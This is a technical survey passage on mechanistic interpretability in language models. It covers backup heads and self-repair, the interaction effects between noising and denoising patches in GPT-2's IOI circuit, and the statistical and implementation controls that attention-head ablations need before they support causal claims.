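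## Backup heads and interactions that head-by-head scores miss

Most effect-based selection methods measure or estimate the effect of one head or edge at a time, with the rest of the model intact. If two heads do the same job, these methods can therefore miss both.

Suppose that heads A and B feed the same output, and that the logit difference is 3 when the model finds the answer and 0 when it does not. The heads could combine in three ways:

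| Arrangement | Both work | Only one works | Neither works | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AND (both needed) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Adding (each gives half) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A zero in either of the last two columns means the test misses both heads. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend removal to find AND structures and restoration to find OR structures. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for circuits built from the three arrangements. It also shows that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every edge of an AND but only one edge of each OR. A search for a small, faithful circuit can therefore discard a redundant head without lowering the circuit's score.

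### Self-repair beyond the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when they ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 Small and other heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that was completing factual statements. They measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

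For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of the ablated layer's output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, also contributed to the recovery by lowering it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

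The Chinchilla model showed backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was the cause, is therefore not necessary, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour models that still work without them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual statements to ordinary text. They defined

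self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. On average it was incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the contribution removed.

Part of it comes from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

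change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

For example, if a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure rough. Normalisation should matter less for the IOI task, because the same rescaling adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

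In a second mechanism, MLP neurons partly cancel a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is removed. A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the most responsive neuron in the final layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But different neurons respond to different prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

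Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, in which each layer improves on a running guess at the next word. If one head fails to move a name, the residual stream still records that the name is needed, and a later head can move it. They found some support for this: backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have backups, which counts against the explanation, although this observation was informal.

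They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that, as with most of the IOI heads they tested, ablation only releases opposition that was already there. To test this, they varied the signal in one or two neurons that support a true-or-false answer. A strength λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. A later component r then contributes

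E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and a negative γ means that r opposes the signal. A component that waited for a failure would stay flat and then switch on, whereas steady opposition gives a straight line.

Across four instruction-tuned models, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of its range, which is good evidence that those components don't act like switches. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may not hold elsewhere.

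### Patching in both directions

All of these studies compare a head's contribution with the effect of removing it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead compare two ways of patching the same head, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls noising and denoising. Noising inserts the head's output from the comparison prompt into the run on the original prompt, and denoising does the reverse. The two measure different things, although researchers often treat them as measures of the same quantity.

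The comparison needs four runs. Here a is an IOI prompt, a′ is a prompt with the same template and three unrelated names, and M is the head:

| Run on | Head's output from | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| IOI prompt | IOI prompt | Y(a) |
| IOI prompt | Three-name prompt | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Three-name prompt | IOI prompt | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Three-name prompt | Three-name prompt | Y(a′) |

Noising compares the first two runs, and denoising the last two:

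measured effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the interaction effect:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

The measured effect is therefore the pure effect plus the interaction. In the literature on causal mediation, these three quantities are called the natural indirect effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, respectively. In the OR arrangement above, the pure effect is 3, the interaction is −3 and the measured effect is 0. In the AND arrangement, the pure effect is 0, and the interaction and the measured effect are both 3.

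The interaction arises because a patch changes only one route through the model. The residual stream carries information past every head, and the other heads in the layer add their own outputs. Later layers apply a nonlinear function to the combination.

The name mover L9H9 shows how large the interaction can be. Averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, its values are

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

Inserting L9H9's output into the three-name run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing that output from the IOI run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294. Noising is the more common method, and a researcher who used it alone would measure about a ninth of the pure effect found by insertion.

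The pure effect doesn't measure L9H9's true importance either, since it describes the head in a run where the task does not arise. The negative name movers probably account for part of the gap. The three-name prompt contains no "Mary" for them to attend to and suppress, so they would not reduce L9H9's contribution as they normally do.

### What each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small by each effect, from the most helpful to the most harmful. These are some of the heads in the IOI circuit:

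| Head | Class | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Measured effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
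| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Ranking heads by measured effect places backup heads too low. The four that behave most like name movers fall from ranks 4–12 by pure effect to ranks 15–128. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads, to match the size of the hand-validated circuit, would lose only L9H0 of these four. The fall of L9H6, a name mover, is more serious because removing it from the intact model raises the logit difference. A signed ranking therefore puts it third from last, although it would rank ninth by absolute size.

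Of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the early part of the circuit, only L5H5 ranks in the top 26 by pure effect, whereas all nine do by measured effect. These heads only help to steer the name movers away from "John", and that cannot produce "Mary" when the prompt contains neither name.

The top 26 heads by measured effect include 19 of the circuit's heads, and the top 26 by pure effect include 14. Together, the two lists include 23. The three missing from both, L10H7, L11H10 and L11H2, lower the logit difference in either direction, so ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would help to find them.

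The averages also leave out how much the pure effect varies across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Interactions between heads

A negative interaction suggests that something else makes a head partly redundant, but does not identify what. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads together. For two heads or groups A and B, with Y(A) as the logit difference when A is ablated, the cross-interaction is

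Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(neither)

It equals the change in A's measured effect when B is removed. A positive value means that A matters more without B, as expected if A is a backup for B. This sign convention is the opposite of the one used for a single head's interaction, so an OR arrangement now gives a positive value.

Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, failed this test, as their effects changed by less than 0.02 when the name movers were ablated. L10H2's effect did rise, from 0.05 to 0.31, although its own interaction was only −0.07. L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These results show that the label "backup name mover" covers heads with different relations to the name movers. They don't show that Wang and colleagues' measurements were wrong, because Wang and colleagues chose all eight backups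 by a different measure, their direct effect on the logits after the ablation.

The eight backups' effects rose by 1.06 in total, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of that. The effect of the negative name mover L10H7 rose by 1.52, from −1.25 to 0.27. The largest changes therefore came from heads that had been reducing support for the right answer. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better than the idea that backup heads are inactive until they take over.

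Other parts of the circuit depend on each other in sequence. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier circuit head had negative cross-interactions, so each head matters less once the other is ablated. The strongest was −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. MLP layers also interact. On the Greater-Than task, ablating the second MLP layer lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 that the separate effects add up to.

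The most surprising result concerns the circuit as a whole:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating all the heads reduces the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone does, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. If the circuit and the other 118 heads acted independently, ablating both would reduce it by 6.19. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

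Replacing every head's output with its value on the three-name prompt makes the last token's computation match that prompt's, where the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" or "John". But replacing only the circuit's outputs creates a mixture that no real prompt would produce, and this mixture favours "John". A large fall after ablating a circuit can therefore include damage caused by the remaining heads, so it does not cleanly measure the circuit's contribution.

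### Why the comparison prompt matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on three things:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ · H · δ_B

δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head. H is the average curvature of the later layers' response, meaning how far it departs from a straight line. If any of the three is zero, so is the interaction.

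Similar prompts keep both changes small, so the two rankings agree more closely. The table gives the rank correlation between them in GPT-2 Small, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

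Close agreement does not mean the rankings are right. When the comparison prompt exchanges the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by measured effect, although one of them, L5H5, ranks second when the comparison prompt has three unrelated names. This is probably because the induction heads supply the position of the repeated name's first occurrence, which stays the same when the names are exchanged throughout the sentence. A comparison prompt can therefore keep interactions small by hiding the heads that depend on them.

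In compiled models, by contrast, later layers seldom combine signals in a way that produces curvature. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore usually has the same effect whatever the others are doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A discovery method can therefore recover a compiled circuit perfectly without being tested on the redundancy that makes L9H9 hard to measure.

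### Interactions and model size

On the IOI task with three-name prompts, agreement between the two rankings falls from 0.51 in GPT-2 Small to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, so a missing mechanism doesn't explain the drop. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL and models from the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Agreement was generally lower in larger models, but it didn't fall steadily with size. On the IOI task it was lowest in GPT-2 Medium, although GPT-2 XL has more than four times as many parameters. On Greater-Than it was lowest in GPT-2 XL, at 0.10.

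The number of heads may also affect these figures. A rank correlation counts every head, including those with almost no effect. In GPT-2 Small, the heads ranked 52nd and 63rd by pure effect differ by about 0.001 logits, so their order is close to arbitrary. If a larger model has a greater share of heads with almost no effect, agreement could be lower even if its important heads interact no more than those in a smaller model.

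Lower agreement is also not evidence of more self-repair, because both AND and OR arrangements separate the rankings. In fact, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that self-repair on the IOI task weakens with size. They studied six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each, they set the outputs of the heads that promote the right name to zero, adding heads until the direct contribution removed came to 0.5 logits. They then split what happened next:

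loss at the output = D − R − B − N

D is the contribution removed, R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the extra contribution from all other components, and N is the effect of normalisation. In Pythia 410M, R, B and N together restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation removed. In Pythia 12B, they restored only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of 0.38.

Much of the difference comes from suppression that was present before the ablation. Copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so ablation could release far more suppression in the smallest. Other heads also responded less in larger models. In a related test that removed about 0.8 logits, they offset about 80% of the loss that remained after this release in Pythia 410M and about 9% in Pythia 12B.

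Gupta and colleagues identified the heads automatically, so labeling errors could affect how they divide the repair between suppression and backup. The total repair is less vulnerable to these errors, because calculating it requires only the contribution removed and the change in the output. Zero ablation may exaggerate some responses, but it does not create them all. When Gupta and colleagues instead reduced the precision of ten heads' weights in Pythia 410M, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

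Heads that make the same direct contribution could have a small ablation effect in Pythia 410M and a large one in Pythia 12B if the smaller model compensates more for their removal. A larger ablation effect is therefore not enough to show that a bigger model relies more on a mechanism.

GPT-2 may also be an unusual model in which to study self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output during ordinary processing in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Each layer cancels more when the one before it writes more strongly, so weakening a layer should also reduce the cancellation that follows. In those five families, this could add a source of apparent self-repair that a study of GPT-2 would miss.

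### The cost of testing groups

Ablating heads in groups can expose redundancy, but the groups are hard to choose. GPT-2 Small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, one of which is the three name movers. GPT-2 XL has about 287 million. Testing sets of every size in GPT-2 Small would take about 2 × 10⁴³ ablations for each choice of comparison prompt.

Wang and colleagues avoided this search because they already knew which heads moved names. Sorting heads into seven classes leaves only 21 pairs of classes to test. Knowing the main heads also makes single tests more useful. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and scored the other heads, the score for distinguishing the eight backups rose to 0.94, from 0.60 in the intact model, where 0.5 is chance. Both shortcuts depend on labels that most models do not have.

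Measuring each head's interaction takes much less computation. Each pair of prompts requires two patched runs per head, or 288 in GPT-2 Small and 2,400 in GPT-2 XL, plus the two unaltered runs. A large interaction indicates that the head's measured effect depends on the rest of the model, and can suggest where to try group ablations, but it does not reliably identify backup heads. L10H10 has an interaction of −0.368 but gains nothing when the name movers are ablated, while L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.074 and gains 0.26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the values in GPT-2 Small because the roles of its heads had already been identified. They warn that where several functions share the same heads, an interaction may mix many relationships and be hard to interpret.

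## What an ablation must control for before it supports a causal claim

Apart from interactions between heads, an ablation can mislead because the code may remove something other than the chosen head, the measure may miss the damage, or the head may owe its high score to the particular prompts in the sample. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked for these three problems in GPT-2 Small with a simple copying task. The prompt lists four common words and a full stop, then repeats the first three. After "cat blue run tree. cat blue run", for example, the right answer is "tree". Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell.

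### Removing one head and nothing else

Each head in GPT-2 Small computes 64 numbers for a token. The code joins the 12 heads' numbers into a list of 768, multiplies the list by the layer's output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as a sum with a switch for each head:

a = Σᵢ ξᵢ · hᵢ · Wᵢ

where hᵢ is what head i computes, Wᵢ is the part of the output matrix that applies to it, and ξᵢ is 1 normally and 0 for an ablated head. Setting one switch to zero removes that head's contribution and leaves the other 11 alone.

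An ablation should zero a head's 64 numbers before the multiplication by the output matrix. Each of the 768 numbers in the result mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them doesn't remove a single head. Suppose a layer has two heads that compute 2 and 3, and the output matrix produces their sum and their difference, 5 and −1. Removing the first head before the multiplication gives 3 and −3. Zeroing the first number afterwards gives 0 and −1, which is not what removing either head would give.

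Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared its results with those of the correct method. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a related model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The error is not apparent from the faulty method's output, because the method still changes the logits and produces a ranking. Huang's code therefore first checks that the intervention changes only the requested head's numbers and that undoing it restores the original output.

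### The replacement value and other settings

Even when the code removes the right head, the result depends on what replaces it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven model families, using individual units (single activations) instead of heads. It reports that the two methods' effects had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The two replacements are nearly the same in the first five families because the average activation there is close to zero, which is often not the case in GPT-2.

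If heads behave like units in this respect, zero ablation removes a constant background from GPT-2 that hardly exists in many other models. A result from Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads that matter for mathematical word problems. Ablating them with zeros lowered the score by 40.6%, and ablating them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. Huang used only zero ablation, and used it on GPT-2 models, where the choice between zeros and averages seems to matter most.

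Mean ablation can leave so much in place that ablating different groups of heads has similar effects. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean-ablating either of two groups of heads lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers relied on zero ablation instead and claimed only that the model needs the heads in the sense that removing them completely harms performance.

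The same sensitivity affects tests of whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, and changed the procedure in several ways:

| Change to the original test | Effect on faithfulness |
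|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replace with values from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than for the other prompts |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

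The change from ablating whole heads to ablating connections matters most for testing the circuit as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads, which left other connections between the listed heads intact. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The same set of heads can therefore score 87% under one procedure and well over 100% under another.

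The last row concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent and took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model only on average.

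Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of these extreme scores are harmless. They automatically found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M. The worst scores came from prompts on which the model barely distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than elsewhere. This explains the outliers, but it explains less well why scores also differed widely within the middle half of the IOI prompts. Zhang and colleagues' finding that the circuit misses most of the model's errors suggests that part of that spread is real.

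Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit being tested only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name.

Compiled models, whose correct circuit follows from a program, show that the result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. In the model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but searched with values from other inputs, which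 is why ACDC appeared to do badly on compiled models when it used those values. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the search and had all the methods ablate connections. ACDC and two other algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The values an ablation inserts can also add information. One circuit in Pythia 2.8B identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every activation in the model with its average leaves accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Inserting activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport lowers accuracy to 0%, because those activations favor a wrong answer. A fall below chance therefore reflects the information inserted as well as the information lost.

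### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 Small gave the right word in 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts but got none of the simple additions in the control task right. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, so no ablation could appear to harm addition. Accuracy that starts near 100% can show large losses, but it doesn't change if ablating a head makes the model much less confident without changing its first choice. For example, an ablation that lowers the logit difference on an IOI prompt from 3.56 to 0.5 leaves the right name ahead and accuracy unchanged.

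Huang therefore used the natural log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 for addition (about 0.06%). It can rise or fall from either average.

Unlike the logit difference, the log-probability of the right name falls whenever probability moves to any other word, so general damage to the model lowers it even if the model still prefers the right name to the wrong one. Log-probability is a sensitive measure of harm, but researchers need a separate test to find out whether the harm concerns the task.

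### Selection and chance

A head can have one of the largest measured effects among 144 because it matters or partly by chance in the sample of prompts, and measuring it again on the same prompts would not separate the two. Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half, picked the top five heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. All 144 heads ranked in almost the same order in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so chance had little effect here.

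A real effect may still be no larger than that of other heads. Huang compared the five with 1,000 random sets of five from the whole model, and with 1,000 matched controls, which had the same number of heads from each layer but none of the selected ones. Matching by layer matters because every later component can read the output of an early head, so early heads may do more damage whatever their function. The p-value is

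p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is how many of them have at least as large an effect as the selected heads. With few random sets, even a perfect result cannot give a small p-value:

| Random sets | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Many studies use far fewer than 1,000 random sets of heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for instance, compares its selected heads with five random sets of each size, drawn from the whole model without matching the selected heads' layers.

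Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how misleading a single random set can be. They studied models that answer questions about images, and selected sets of 100 heads by their attention to the relevant part of the image. In one test they forced the selected heads to attend to a chosen region and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84. One selected set scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. A researcher who compared it with only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads were far better or far worse than chance.

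The other test blocked the heads' attention to the image. The 250 random sets hardly varied in this test, and two of the selected sets lay 17 and 19 standard deviations above their average. Blocking the 100 heads that attend most to images overall had no effect, so the amount of attention to the image does not by itself explain the result. The number of random sets a study needs depends on how much they vary, which a researcher cannot learn from a single set.

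Huang's results for both models were as follows, with effects in units of natural log-probability:

| Measurement on new prompts | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, effect on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, effect on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers, effect on copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
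| Random heads, effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 Small, ablating one of the selected heads lowered the typical probability of the right word from about 44% to about 29%. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched this drop, which gives the minimum p-value of 0.001. These figures average five separate ablations, so they do not show the effect of removing all five heads at once or whether any of the heads compensate for each other's loss.

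The five heads were also almost certain to beat random heads, because Huang chose them for having the largest effects and the ranking barely changed on new prompts. The controls confirm that the effects are reproducible and large for heads in those layers. The same comparison is a harder test for heads picked by their attention pattern, because selecting them that way doesn't ensure that they affect the output.

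### Whether the effect is specific to the task

Ablating the selected heads in GPT-2 Small also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to the additions by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not clearly (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task and to reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the effect on copying again exceeded both controls, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference between the tasks was clearly larger than for random sets (p = 0.001).

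Addition is an awkward control task because GPT-2 Small cannot do it. When the model assigns a very low probability to an answer, a change in that answer's log-probability may have little to do with any ability. A task that the model performs well would have given a clearer comparison, but Huang did not try other control tasks.

The five heads (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0) give a further reason for doubt. Four are in the first two layers. The copying task has the same structure as the repeated-sequence test for induction heads, but none of the five is among the IOI circuit's four induction heads, two of which (L5H5 and L6H9) score highly on that test. The three heads in layer 0 cannot be induction heads in the usual sense, because there are no earlier heads whose output they could use.

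One possible explanation is that several induction heads can do the copying, so removing one has little effect, while the early heads process the words for everything that follows. Huang did not test this explanation and does not claim that the five heads perform induction. The experiment shows that a set of heads can pass a matched control on new prompts even if it leaves out the heads that best fit the expected mechanism.

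Circuits found by automatic methods often have the same weakness. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, from models with two to four billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. They then measured

specificity gap = loss on a task from ablating its own circuit − average loss on it from ablating the other tasks' circuits

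Ablating the circuit for an unrelated task was almost as harmful as ablating the task's own circuit. With circuits from EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With circuits from a second method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

Much of this overlap comes from MLPs, which make up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, so the result applies less directly to lists of heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of those heads, L4H10, mostly attends to the start of the text. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recurred in the circuits for at least half of that task's prompts.

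### Whether the result is stable

By 2024, researchers had begun to apply formal statistical tests to circuits. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI circuit fails three strict conditions. Circuits they tested in compiled models met all three, so the conditions are achievable, at least in models built to meet them. In two very small trained models, an induction circuit met two of the conditions and a circuit for completing Python documentation met one.

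Their comparisons also revealed a limit of random-circuit controls, which can show that the damage is unusual but not how much of it comes from mixing activations from different prompts. Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, as expected. But when they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for heads.

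A more basic concern with automatic methods is that the search might return a different circuit on another sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled sets of prompts for each of three tasks, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The average overlap between two circuits' connections was 0.561, and circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. Méloux et al. tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

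Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects in GPT-2 Small by real patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, the fastest gradient estimate, it often exceeded the average. The search then applies a sharp cut-off to these noisy averages, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

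The overlap figures call for some caution because many of the circuits were tiny. In one comparison of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 connections. Replacing one connection in a six-connection circuit lowers the overlap to 0.71. These circuits also gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations of it, and their instability may be weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

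Wu and colleagues showed that a better estimate removes part of the problem. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step between two prompts the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step:

score = Σₖ gradientₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the activation at step k. On four models from GPT-2 Small to Pythia 2.8B, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Differences in wording were harder to overcome. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. An average over both groups would describe neither, and a larger sample would not help.

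Researchers can also report how much their results vary with the search settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats a search under many settings and records how often each connection survives, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the researcher's choices.

### Error bounds that survive an adaptive search

A standard confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, researchers look at results as they arrive, stop when the answer seems clear and go back to cases that look suspicious. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes bounds that remain valid under these habits. For a score between 0 and 1, an ordinary 95% interval after n tests can use the margin

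√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), with δ = 0.05

which is 0.030 for 2,000 tests. To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error allowances add up to δ however long the experiment runs, so the chance that the true value ever falls outside the interval is at most 5%. The price is a wider margin, 0.070 after 2,000 tests. A second construction, which takes account of how much the scores vary, reduced it to about 0.005 in tests on the IOI task.

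Concentrating on suspicious cases would normally bias the average, because the sample would contain too many of them. Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each score by

weight = probability of this test under the original plan / probability under the adaptive plan

and by always drawing some tests from the original plan, so that no weight becomes very large. The result still estimates the average that the researcher first set out to measure.

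Asiaee applied the bounds to IOI circuits with three to 13 heads. The score was the share of normal behaviour that returns when the heads' original activations are inserted into a run on an altered prompt. All the circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972, and with the tighter bounds about 100 tests were enough to establish a score of at least 0.90. The three name movers passed on their own, but inserting their output supplies the answer directly, so this does not mean that the other heads are unnecessary in a normal run. The score is also capped at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model's normal behaviour still gets a perfect score. The bounds make the estimate of the score reliable, but they do not correct these limitations.

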